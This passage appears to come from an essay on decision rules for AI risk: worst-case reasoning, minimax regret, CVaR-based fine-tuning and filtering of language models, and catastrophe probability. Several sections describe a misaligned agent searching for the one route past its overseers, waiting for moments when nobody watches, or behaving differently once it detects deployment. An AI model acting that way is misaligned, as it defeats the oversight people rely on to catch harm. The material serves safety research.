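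Manski describes compromise rules for people who trust their probabilities only roughly. These rules take the worst average over a range of probabilities. If the designer puts the chance that somebody cares between 0.5% and 2%, the worst average regret is 10 for draining the pond and 19.9 for leaving it alone, so she should drain it. The result depends on her judgement of how wide the range should be. If it extends to 5%, the worst average regret for draining rises to 25 and she should leave the pond alone.

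### Reasons to assume the worst

Alignment researchers often include extreme cases on purpose, and others often object that these cases are far-fetched. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argues that researchers have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst, and that each calls for a different reply to this objection. (In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, "worst-case" has a narrower meaning, namely technical work to prevent astronomical amounts of suffering.)

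One reason to measure the worst case is that a misaligned AI optimises against the people checking it. If ten clever people check its proposals for hidden traps, it will probably find a trap they miss. This is true even though harmful actions are a tiny share of all possible actions, because the AI is searching for them. An objector has to show that the AI is not searching for harmful actions, or that such actions do not exist or are too hard to find.

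Another argument is that most of the options are bad, even though nobody is choosing them for being bad. For example, most of the policies that training can reach may be misaligned. But training doesn't select for harm, so if half of those policies were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. The dispute here is about the actual proportion of aligned policies. Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had mixed up these two arguments.

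Cryptographers plan for the worst case for a different reason. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even if they think this unlikely, because a method that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. One commenter added that the worst case is often much easier to reason about than a realistic average. Another replied that in machine learning it usually makes the problem impossible, because no method predicts well in every conceivable world. A third answered that low worst-case regret is still a sensible goal, even where good predictions are not.

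Some researchers work on bad scenarios because their work makes the most difference there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, *p*, follows a logistic curve in the amount of alignment progress. The slope of this curve is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so a little progress helps about 25 times as much when *p* is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. An optimist should therefore work on worlds that are worse than she expects, and a pessimist on worlds that are better. A commenter pointed out that worlds where *p* is near 50% lose this advantage if everybody else is already working on them.

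Finally, many individually unlikely dangers may add up. A terrorist joining the team that labels training data is an unlikely cause of disaster, but Shlegeris thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. He also credits Ryan Greenblatt with the more general point that people tend to be too optimistic when they plan.

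Mary Phuong suggested sorting these arguments into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to concentrate on the cases where they do. Only the first kind should raise a measure of how much an agent is expected to lose. An adversary, or a set of options that are mostly bad, is a reason of this kind. The cryptographer's motive is a reason to design for a large loss even when there is no reason to expect one.

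### Agents that choose when to misbehave

Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has produced a misaligned agent, and that such an agent would have ten ways to get past its overseers. The overseers block nine of them. The risk falls to 0.1% if the agent picks a way at random, but stays at 1% if it looks for the one that still works. A change in training that makes such agents half as likely would halve the risk, because training is not a search for the worst agent it could produce. So worst-case reasoning applies to what a misaligned agent would do, while ordinary probability applies to whether training has produced one.

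The cryptographer's motive applies here too, because safeguards that hold against an agent searching for gaps will also hold against one that stumbles into them. The argument from marginal impact does not depend on whether the agent can choose. The argument from an adversary depends on the agent's ability, since closing nine gaps out of ten helps considerably against an agent too weak to find the tenth.

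The meaning of agent B's one-in-a-million probability also depends on whether B chooses when to cause the disaster. If the disaster results from a chance combination of orders, testers could in principle measure its frequency. If B waits for a moment when nobody is watching, the frequency depends on how often such moments occur, and overseers who relax after a long quiet spell will make them more common.

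### Training against the worst environment

During training, developers can use an adversary of their own to pick the environments in which the agent does worst. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried this as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Their example is a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, and the two are hard to tell apart in training.

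Suppose the mouse's return always lies between 0 and 1, and training stops once the mouse's average return is within ε of the best possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α on average. Training can therefore stop with such a mouse when α is no larger than ε. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse may get nothing.

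Minimax regret rules this out. Because the agent can see which maze it is in, a single policy could be optimal in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese in the corner of a maze. In another, the cheese was on a dish, and the mouse might learn to seek the dish instead. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels, where the right and wrong goals require different behaviour, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The standard method drew levels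 at random from this mix. The regret-based methods kept a store of the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on those. The most flexible of them, ACCEL, also edited stored levels to make similar ones.

Agents trained with the standard method learned the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels were revealing in the corner and keys worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% revealing levels, and some succeeded with fewer. In the dish world, standard training protected less against the wrong goal after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

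These methods need an estimate of the best achievable return in each level. When the researchers computed it exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every share they tried above zero. When they instead used the agent's best return so far, ACCEL did worse than standard training in the keys world. The agent rarely scored well in the revealing levels by chance, so its estimated regret there was small.

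The researchers also trained agents with maximin, using an adversary that searched for the levels with the lowest return. These agents failed even in ordinary levels. In the corner world, about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. No agent can score in such a maze, so its regret is zero and a regret-seeking adversary discards it.

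The minimax regret guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can reach and where the reward is reliable. When training contained no revealing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create some. An agent that can tell deployment from training creates a similar problem. If no training level contains the signs of a real deployment, low regret in training gives no assurance about what the agent will do when those signs appear.

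### Value functions that pass every test

A developer might instead test the agent's values before deployment and reject any that differ too much from human values. Cross and colleagues study this approach in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They call a value function catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly drives the average human value of the outcome to the lowest possible level, and they work out which tests such a function can pass.

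In a world with finitely many states, an agent passes the test if it disagrees with humans about no more than a set share of them. The railway agent that rates a crash at 1 disagrees about one state in four, so it passes any test that tolerates 25% disagreement. If people regard no state as perfect, some catastrophic value function passes any test that tolerates even one wrong state. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 states, so a tolerance of one in a million is too lax because it still allows one wrong state. Perfect states make catastrophic value functions easier to exclude, since such a function has to misjudge all of them as well as the disaster. With 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, any tolerance below 5.1% excludes every catastrophic value function.

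In a continuous world, no limit above zero on the average error of an AI's value function rules out the worst outcome. The function can match the human one almost everywhere but have a spike at the state people like least. If the spike is narrow enough, the average error stays within the limit, but a strong enough optimiser will still reach that state.

Even an agent that cares about everything people care about can produce a bad outcome. Suppose a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but weighs them differently from the owner. It may serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. It still wastes no resources, since it ends up at a point where neither quantity can rise without the other falling. How bad this is for the owner depends on how much she dislikes the worst such point.

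If the set for minimax regret contains every value function that passes such a test, the maximum regret can therefore be as large as the world allows, and in the continuous case stricter testing does not reduce it. But Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that catastrophic value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They admit that the value function with the spike is not particularly natural, and expect that most natural value functions that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Shlegeris's distinction matters here because training does not search for the spike, so the risk depends on how common such value functions are among those training might produce.

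After deployment, though, the agent searches for whatever it values most, so any spike is dangerous. Cross and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how hard agents optimise. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from some top share of its possible actions instead of taking the best one. If one action in a million is disastrous and the agent picks evenly from its top 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, however highly it rates the disastrous action.

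### Malice and indifference

A maximum over all possible value functions includes the exact reverse of the principal's own. As with normalised regret, agents are then compared with an enemy of the principal, although most of the worry is about indifferent agents. Maximin similarly treats nature as an opponent who wants the decision-maker to lose. In the earlier example, where policies range in value from 100 to −900, an indifferent agent that destroys everything the principal has leaves a value of 0. The regret is 100, only a tenth of the maximum.

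The reply is that an upper bound is safe to rely on even when it is loose. Suppose an agent can spend at most 50 and somebody can undo everything else it does at no cost. Then even a malicious agent can't cause a loss above 50, and the principal doesn't need to know the agent's goals. If she can accept that loss, she can accept whatever an indifferent agent would do under the same limits. One commenter on Shlegeris's post said that a solution acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average. Another warned that the best available worst case is often unacceptable, and then the bound can't justify any action.

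A loose bound is also a poor way to rank the alternatives. Suppose one set of restrictions makes the agent nearly useless, and so limits the loss to 200 if the agent is malicious and 150 if it is indifferent. A lighter set limits the loss to 900 if the agent is malicious and 5 if it is indifferent. The heavy restrictions have the lower maximum loss, but their expected loss is lower only if the probability that the agent is malicious is above about 17%.

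## Conditional value at risk

Expected regret weights agent B's disaster by its probability, while maximum loss counts it in full however improbable it is. Tail measures fall between the two because they cover only the worst fraction β of outcomes (the tail fraction) but still depend on how likely those outcomes are. The two in common use, value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR), come from finance.

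### What value at risk leaves out

A bank that reports a daily VaR of 10 million at 1% expects to lose more than that on at most one day in a hundred. VaR marks where the tail of the loss distribution begins but doesn't measure how large the losses in the tail are. Agent B loses more than 1 only once in a million runs, so its VaR at 1% is 1, and it would still be 1 if the disaster caused a loss of a trillion instead of a million.

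A smaller tail fraction doesn't help much. B's VaR is also 1 at every smaller tail fraction down to one in a million, and below that it jumps to 1,000,000. C's VaR is 0 at 1% and 500 at anything less. VaR at a single tail fraction therefore either leaves out the disaster or shows only its size.

This problem is worse if the developer also trains on VaR. An agent that minimises VaR at 1% has no reason to avoid losses that occur in fewer than 1% of runs, however large they are. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen et al., 2025) objects on similar grounds to methods that limit a quantile of a language model's harmfulness, because a quantile often understates the risk further out in the tail.

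### Averaging the worst cases

CVaR at tail fraction β is the average loss over the worst share β of outcomes. If agent B runs a million times and the disaster happens once, the worst 1% are 10,000 runs, of which one loses 1,000,000 and the other 9,999 lose 1 each. The CVaR at β = 0.01 is therefore 1,009,999 / 10,000, or about 101.

Many texts define CVaR as the average of the losses beyond VaR. For a smooth distribution this comes to the same thing, but B's losses are lumpy. The average of its losses above 1 is 1,000,000, and the average of its losses of 1 or more is 2, its ordinary expected loss. Neither is the average over the worst 1%. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids the problem:

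CVaR = the minimum over η of { η + E[(L − η)₊] / β }

Here η is a trial threshold, E[…] is the average over runs, and (L − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. For agent B at 1%, a threshold of 0 gives about 200 and a threshold of 2 gives about 102. The minimum is at η = 1, where the average excess is 999,999 / 1,000,000. Dividing that by 0.01 gives about 100, and adding η gives about 101.

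The minimum falls at VaR because of how the two terms change when η rises by a small amount. The first term grows by that amount. The second term shrinks by the same amount times the chance of exceeding η, divided by β. Raising η therefore lowers the sum as long as the chance of exceeding it is greater than β, which stops being true at VaR. The minimisation thus gives both VaR and CVaR. This is convenient in training, because a developer can adjust η in the same small steps used to adjust the agent, without first having to sort the outcomes and cut off the tail.

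An agent that minimises CVaR at 1% would accept a certain loss of up to 101 per run to avoid B's gamble, while one that minimises expected loss would accept only up to 2. A weakness of CVaR is that if losses are so heavy-tailed that the expected loss is infinite, CVaR is also infinite at every tail fraction.

### CVaR as a limit on wrong probabilities

An agent's CVaR is also the highest expected loss obtainable by changing the probabilities of its outcomes, provided that none is multiplied by more than 1/β and they still add up to 1. At β = 1%, the limit is a factor of 100. The chance of B's disaster can then rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, so the disaster contributes 100 to the expected loss and the ordinary runs contribute about 1.

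At β = 1 the critic can't change the probabilities, so CVaR equals the expected loss. As β shrinks, she can move more probability onto the worst outcome. Once she can move all of it there, CVaR equals the maximum loss. This happens when β reaches 1% for agent C and one in a million for agent B.

This reading suggests a use for CVaR that has little to do with risk aversion. If a developer thinks her tests may have understated the chance of a failure by a factor of up to 100, the CVaR at 1% is the worst expected loss compatible with that much error. It resembles Manski's compromise rules, which take the worst average over a range of probabilities. But CVaR can't correct for a disaster to which the developer's model gives a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

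CVaR can also distinguish between agents that have the same maximum loss. Both railway agents in the previous section could crash the trains, so both had a maximum loss of 0.9. At a tail fraction of 1%, the agent with human values has a CVaR of about 0.38, while the agent that likes crashes has a CVaR of 0.9.

The price is that nothing outside the tail counts at all. An agent that loses 500 in every run has the same CVaR at 1% as agent C, which loses nothing in 99 runs out of 100. Few principals would be indifferent between them. (CVaR also conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is a large part of the dispute over whether anyone should use it to make decisions.)

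### The tail fraction decides the ranking

The three agents come out in four different orders as β changes:

| Tail fraction β | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Order, smallest figure first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 10 | 2 | 5 | B, C, A |
| 25% | 10 | 5 | 20 | B, A, C |
| 1% | 10 | 101 | 500 | A, B, C |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10,001 | 500 | A, C, B |
| One in a million | 10 | 1,000,000 | 500 | A, C, B |

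The ranking of B and C reverses at a tail fraction of about 0.2%. A principal choosing between them would pick B if she averaged over the worst 1% of runs and C if she averaged over the worst 0.1%. Only the tail fraction differs between the two cases, and 1% sounds cautious enough to someone who hasn't seen the row for 0.1%.

B does well at 1% because nothing went wrong in 9,999 of the 10,000 runs being averaged. If the tail fraction β is far above the probability of the event the principal fears, the average dilutes that event, as the mean does, though less. This suggests setting β near that probability, but the principal often lacks even a rough estimate of it.

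*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked at how other fields choose the tail fraction and found no universally accepted procedure. People usually take a value from regulation, or try several and see how much the result changes. Studies of energy systems often use values between 1% and 10%. Some behavioural researchers have inferred from people's choices the tail fraction that best explains them. This might show how cautious a group of users is, but not how cautious the developer of a dangerous system ought to be.

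### Coherence, and what happens when risks add up

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed conditions that a sensible measure of risk should satisfy. They called a measure that satisfies all of them coherent. In terms of losses, there are four:

- Monotonicity: if one agent loses at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed loss to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
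- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two activities together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

Translation invariance and positive homogeneity ensure that changing the reference point or the unit of utility cannot change which agent looks safer. Subadditivity is more useful in practice, because it guarantees that if a developer limits the risk at each warehouse, the risk for the whole business is at most the sum of those limits.

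VaR is not subadditive, as two copies of agent C show. Each copy has a 1% chance of losing 500, so each has a VaR of 0 at a tail fraction of 1%. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1.99%, which is more than 1%, so the VaR of the pair is 500. A company that reported VaR separately for each warehouse could correctly report zero for every warehouse while the whole business had a VaR well above zero. It could also remove a risk from its reports by dividing an operation into smaller units.

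The CVaR of one copy is 500. For the pair, the worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.01% in which both copies fail and another 0.99% in which one does. The average loss in those cases is 505, which is less than the 1,000 obtained by adding the two copies' separate CVaRs. CVaR never violates the condition because the critic who changes probabilities must use one set of altered probabilities for the pair, but can choose the worst set for each copy when she judges them separately. The separate figures must therefore add up to at least as much as the figure for the pair.

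Subadditivity applies only to sums of losses, though. If one agent's failure makes another's worse, the combined loss is larger than the sum of the two losses the developer measured separately, and no property of the risk measure will correct for the difference.

Adding runs together can have a large effect on CVaR. Suppose each agent carries out 1,000 independent runs. In the worst 1% of cases, about 19 of agent C's runs fail, so the CVaR of its total loss is about 9,600. Agent A always loses 10,000 in total. Agent B has only a 0.1% chance of a disaster in 1,000 runs, but that still falls within the worst 1% of cases, so the CVaR of its total loss is about 101,000, a thousand times the figure for one run. At the 1% level, C has the highest CVaR of the three agents for a single run but the lowest for the total of 1,000 runs.

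C loses its advantage if all its runs fail together, as they would if the 1% reflected uncertainty about which agent training has produced. The CVaR of C's total would then be 500,000.

### A tail of possible values

Before anyone trained language models on CVaR, researchers in imitation learning applied tail measures to uncertainty about what the principal wants. An imitation learner watches a person perform a task and tries to infer the reward function behind the person's choices, but many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. In 2018, Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum assigned a probability to each candidate reward function and used VaR to bound how far a policy might fall short of the best one. In 2020, they and Marek Petrik published Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning, which picks the policy with the best weighted mix of average performance and CVaR across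 the possible reward functions.

For the designer who sees a 1% chance that somebody cares about the pond, the CVaR at 1% is 500 for draining it and 20 for leaving it alone, so CVaR favours leaving it, as minimax regret did. Unlike minimax regret, CVaR also depends on how sure she is that nobody cares, and at 1% it favours draining once she is more than 99.96% sure. If she keeps her original 1% chance and varies the tail fraction instead, CVaR favours draining once the fraction exceeds 25%.

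Mixing the average with CVaR takes account of outcomes outside the tail, which CVaR alone ignores, but it requires choosing a weight. With a 1% tail, agent B scores better than agent A as long as CVaR gets less than about 8% of the weight.

Taking the tail over reward functions misses some failures, because these methods average over runs first. Suppose B's disaster comes from its own random sampling and would be equally bad under every reward function the principal might have. B's expected regret is then 2 under each of them, so its CVaR across reward functions is also 2. Averaging hides the disaster, as it did when minimax regret averaged over B's sampling within each environment. To catch it, the developer would have to combine runs and reward functions in a single distribution and take its tail. She would also have to choose whether to measure regret or plain utility. The two can disagree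 because the best achievable result differs between reward functions, which is also why minimax regret and maximin can disagree.

### Training language models on their worst outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the average reward. Some safety methods also limit harmfulness, but usually only on average, so many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) replaces the average with CVaR. Its method ranks the outputs in each batch by reward and updates the model on the worst.

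Training only on the worst outputs from the start would fail, because the model would rarely come across a success to learn from. The researchers therefore began with a model that had already learned from positive text and first trained it on whole batches. They then reduced the share of each batch they used, at a constant rate, until only the worst outputs remained.

The researchers used GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, both small by current standards. In one task, the models had to finish a film review in a positive tone. In two others, they had to continue online text without being toxic, although many of the prompts were already toxic. Separate classifiers scored the sentiment and toxicity of the output. The risk-averse models scored better than models with ordinary training, notably on the most negative and toxic prompts. The researchers report that the risk-averse models also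 did better across all prompts.

In one sample output, the risk-averse model avoided a bad score by contradicting the review it was continuing. The review opens by calling the film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off just as it reaches the acting. The model with ordinary training continued with a muddle of praise and complaint and scored −1.50. The risk-averse model wrote that the acting was fantastic and scored +0.69. Whether this is a success depends on whether the principal wants cheerful text or a coherent review.

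A model trained this way has a fixed tail fraction, so changing it means training again. Liu and colleagues instead trained a single model that takes the tail fraction as an input. A small network uses the chosen fraction to blend five sets of adjustments to the model's attention weights, which control how it relates one part of a text to another. Another network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and tail fraction. They trained this network together with the model, using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. They trained the model at tail fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at fractions in between.

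Most of their results are for Pythia-70M, a tiny model with 70 million parameters, though they repeated the work with models of up to 8 billion. They also retrained the earlier method at each tail fraction for comparison, which gives a useful picture of what the choice does. These figures are average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outputs, where higher is better:

| Task and training | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
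|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Harmlessness, trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Film reviews, trained on the worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Film reviews, trained on the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On harmlessness, training on a narrow tail improved the wide average too. On the film reviews there seems to be a trade-off, because the model trained on the narrow tail did much better in the worst 20% of cases but slightly worse overall. However, the review scores varied by about 0.25 between random seeds, so the difference of 0.10 in the last column is weak evidence of a trade-off. The single adjustable model scored 8.54 and 0.67 over the worst 20% on these tasks, about the same as the best models trained for one tail fraction. With another language model as the judge, the separately trained models won 49% to 56% of comparisons. This is a useful check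 because the main scores came from the same sort of reward model that the training had optimised.

The two training methods define the tail differently. Chaudhary and colleagues pool the outputs to all prompts and train on the worst of the pool. Liu and colleagues take the CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt separately, then average over prompts. Consider a model that always loses 500 on one prompt in a hundred and never loses anything on the others. Its pooled CVaR at 1% is 500. Calculated prompt by prompt, its CVaR is 500 for the bad prompts and 0 for the rest, which averages to 5. A model that loses 500 in 1% of its answers to every prompt scores 500 under both methods. A developer who is worried about a few dangerous requests should therefore pool, because averaging over prompts dilutes the losses on those requests, which is what CVaR was supposed to prevent.

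### Limiting the tail without retraining

A developer can also filter a model's outputs without changing the model. In a system Chen and colleagues built in 2025, the model produces several answers to a prompt, a classifier scores each for toxicity, and the system accepts only those that score below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the developer collects human ratings of answers to a sample of prompts. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the accepted answers, or zero if the system accepts none and declines to respond.

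A looser cut-off lets in more answers, so it can only raise this loss. The method estimates the CVaR at each cut-off, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the loosest cut-off at which the result is within a target. If the sample is large, the true CVaR will then be within the target with a chosen confidence (95% in the tests). The guarantee requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the sample, but it holds however the language model works and even if the classifier's scores don't match human judgments. Methods of this type are called conformal risk control.

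The researchers tested the method on 10,000 prompts from a public collection that tends to elicit toxic text from language models. Llama 2 7B wrote 40 answers to each. A standard toxicity classifier stood in for human raters, and a version of it retrained on a biased set of examples served as the system's classifier. The researchers used 60% of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest to check it, with tail fractions of 50%, 25% and 10% and targets between 0.15 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The CVaR stayed within the target even when the system's classifier agreed less well with the ratings, but the system then needed more computing time because it had to draw more answers before it found an acceptable one.

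Counting a refusal as zero loss also makes the problem easier than the one a principal faces. The researchers point out that a system can meet any target by never answering. But a refusal lowers the principal's utility by whatever a good answer would have been worth.

The distribution rarely stays fixed in deployment, particularly if users are trying to break the system. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution and adjusts the cut-off continually. After each round, the controller computes η + (loss − η)₊/β, the quantity whose average appears in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. It tightens the cut-off if the result is above the target and loosens it if the result is below. It also keeps moving η towards the value that would have minimised the average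 over the rounds so far.

The method provably works for any sequence of bounded losses, even if an opponent chooses each one after seeing the cut-off. After T rounds, the CVaR of the losses so far exceeds the target by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. For comparable methods that control an average, the bound is proportional to 1/T, so controlling the tail equally tightly takes many more rounds.

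In the experiments with Llama 3.2 3B, the prompts came from the same collection, and the researchers made the answers steadily more toxic or made their toxicity jump up and down. With a tail fraction of 15% and a target of 0.1, the controller kept the CVaR close to the target in every case. A fixed cut-off, set on the first 1,000 samples, held the CVaR far below the target by rejecting much more than necessary. The adaptive method was therefore more useful in this test, at a level of risk the developer had said she would accept.

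In a second experiment, the controller divided money between American shares and government bonds, using market data from 1991 to 2025. Its average CVaR stayed near the target, but CVaR over the most recent 180 days rose during the 2008 crisis and other periods of stress. The controller cut its holdings of shares as losses came in, because it can adjust only after a loss. An investor or a chat service can usually carry on after a bad week, but an irreversible catastrophe leaves no later rounds in which to tighten the cut-off.

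### From the worst tenth to one in a million

The papers' different notation makes it hard to see how wide these tails are. Liu and colleagues write α for the tail fraction, so their α of 0.1 means the worst 10%. In both filtering papers, β is the share of outcomes outside the tail, so a β of 0.9 also means the worst 10%. None of these three groups of experiments used a tail narrower than 10%, which is 100,000 times as wide as the tail that contains agent B's disaster.

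A limit on CVaR also limits the chance of a very large loss. If losses are never negative and the CVaR is below some level *c*, the chance of losing *c* or more is at most β × CVaR / *c*. For agent B at 1%, with *c* set at the catastrophe threshold of 100,000, this limit is about one in 100,000, which is ten times the true figure but still informative. For the filtered chat model, with a CVaR of 0.1 over the worst 15%, the same calculation allows the worst possible toxicity score in 1.5% of rounds, or 15,000 in a million. A one-in-a-million event could add at most 0.00001 to a CVaR at 10% on this scale, far too little to notice.

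The losses in these experiments also measure how bad a piece of text is, according to another model, rather than what happens after somebody acts on it. Toxicity and sentiment scores have fixed limits or measure tone, and a polite answer that helped somebody sabotage a power grid might score very well. Harmlessness models come closer, and the one Liu and colleagues used covers 19 categories of harm, but they still score only the text. The experiments are good evidence that developers can shift the bad end of a distribution when bad outcomes are common enough to appear in every batch.

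Narrowing the tail would require much more data. In a sample of 6,000 rated prompts, the worst 10% contains 600 prompts, while the worst millionth contains 0.006 on average. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the error of their training updates that grows with 1/β², so going from 10% to one in a million makes the bound ten billion times larger. This bound is pessimistic. If the threshold η is already about right, the error in adjusting it grows more like 1/β, so the same change increases that error by a factor of about 100,000.

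The guarantee for the adaptive filter weakens even faster as the tail shrinks. For a 15% tail, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the CVaR is within 0.1 of the target after roughly 25,000 rounds. For a one-in-a-million tail, their bound guarantees this only after about 6 × 10²⁴ rounds.

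## The probability of catastrophe

A principal who fears one kind of event can simply ask how likely it is. She picks a catastrophe threshold *c*, the smallest loss she counts as a catastrophe, and measures the chance of losing at least that much:

catastrophe probability = P(L ≥ *c*)

With *c* at 100,000, this probability is one in a million per run for agent B and zero for agents A and C. VaR uses the same curve in reverse, taking a probability and giving a loss.

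Nothing else about the distribution affects this probability. An agent that loses 99,999 in every run has a catastrophe probability of zero, the same as an agent that never loses anything. B's probability would also stay the same if the loss from its disaster were a thousand times larger.

The probability of catastrophe doesn't depend on how large the catastrophe is, which is sometimes an advantage. To include human extinction in an expected loss, an analyst has to decide how many smaller losses, such as late orders, it is equivalent to, and that number will determine the result. To include it in the probability of catastrophe, she only has to agree that extinction is past the threshold. The probability also stays finite however heavy the tail is, whereas expected loss and CVaR can be infinite.

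Leaving out ordinary losses is a more serious problem, because an agent can often reduce its probability of catastrophe to zero by doing nothing. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) therefore describes a learning algorithm by both its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no such failure occurs. In these terms, agent A loses 10 with no risk of catastrophe, and agent B loses 1 with a one-in-a-million risk. These numbers alone don't determine which agent is better. A principal who picks A gives up 9 per run to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, which makes sense only if avoiding the catastrophe is worth at least 9 million to her.

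Training on the catastrophe probability alone can also encourage recklessness. Suppose a run is certain to end in a loss of 101,000 unless the agent takes a gamble with a 1% chance of reducing the loss to 99,000 and a 99% chance of increasing it to 100 million. The gamble lowers the catastrophe probability from 100% to 99%, so an agent that minimises this probability would take it.

### Bounds from the average and the tail

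If losses are never negative, the expected loss limits the catastrophe probability. An event that costs at least *c* and has probability *p* contributes at least *p* × *c* to the average, so

P(L ≥ *c*) ≤ E[L] / *c*

Statisticians call this Markov's inequality. For agent B it gives 2/100,000, or one in 50,000.

The limit from CVaR in the previous section, β × CVaR / *c*, is tighter because it uses only the tail. If the chance of a catastrophe were β or more, every outcome in the worst share β would have a loss of at least *c*, so the CVaR would also be at least *c*. If the CVaR is below *c*, then, all the catastrophes fall inside the tail, and the first argument applies to the tail alone.

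Agent B's true probability of catastrophe is one in a million, so the limit from its expected loss is 20 times too high and the limit from its CVaR at 1% is 10 times too high. The first limit is twice the second because ordinary losses make up half of B's expected loss. Both limits share the factor of 10 because the loss from the disaster is ten times the threshold *c*. If the principal raised *c* to 1,000,000, the CVaR limit would be 1.01 in a million, which is almost exact.

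These limits can reassure a principal about one agent, but they are poor for comparing several. The limit from expected loss is one in 10,000 for A, one in 50,000 for B and one in 20,000 for C. B has the lowest limit, yet it is the only one that can cause a catastrophe. The limits also require the true expected loss or CVaR. If tests happen to miss the disaster, their average is too low, and so is any limit calculated from it.

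A low probability of catastrophe does not limit the expected loss. An agent with a catastrophe probability of one in a million might lose 99,999 in every non-catastrophic run, or a trillion in a catastrophic one.

### Where to put the threshold

The choice of threshold affects the ranking as much as the choice of tail fraction does for CVaR:

| Threshold *c* | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Order, smallest figure first |
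|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | one in a million | 1% | B, C, A |
| 100 | 0 | one in a million | 1% | A, B, C |
| 100,000 | 0 | one in a million | 0 | A and C tied, then B |
| 10 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tied |

A threshold is least arbitrary when it marks a level of loss at which the principal's situation changes. If a company can earn back 90,000 but would close after losing 110,000, the larger loss is worse by much more than 20,000, and the threshold belongs somewhere between the two. Without such a change, a threshold of 100,000 treats losses of 99,999 and 100,000 as different in kind for no good reason.

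Some researchers define a catastrophe by whether it can be repaired. For Christiano, a catastrophe is an event so bad that we would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing. By this standard, a large health service regularly has catastrophes but continues to operate, because a fatal error is irreparable for the patient but not for the hospital. A threshold for catastrophe is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whose loss it measures.

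### Catastrophe as the undoing of human work

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by Marklund and colleagues, takes another approach and compares the agent with having no agent, using two reference values. The baseline value is the principal's expected return if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm, but the harm may be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase, so they need a second reference value to show how bad it is.

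They call this the orthogonal value. It is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the principal wants. Formally, the sequence of states comes from the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe, and is independent of the true reward function. For any η between 0 and 1, an agent's performance V is η-catastrophic if

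V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

This covers any performance at or below the baseline when η = 0, but only performance at or below the orthogonal value when η = 1.

Their worked example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares that wraps around at the edges. The principal wants the world to be near one square and far from another, both placed at random. The reward is close to 1 at the good square and −1 at the bad one, and fades with distance. By the time an agent becomes available, people have brought the world to within about ten steps of the good square. If nobody deploys the agent, they keep moving it one step closer on 80% of turns.

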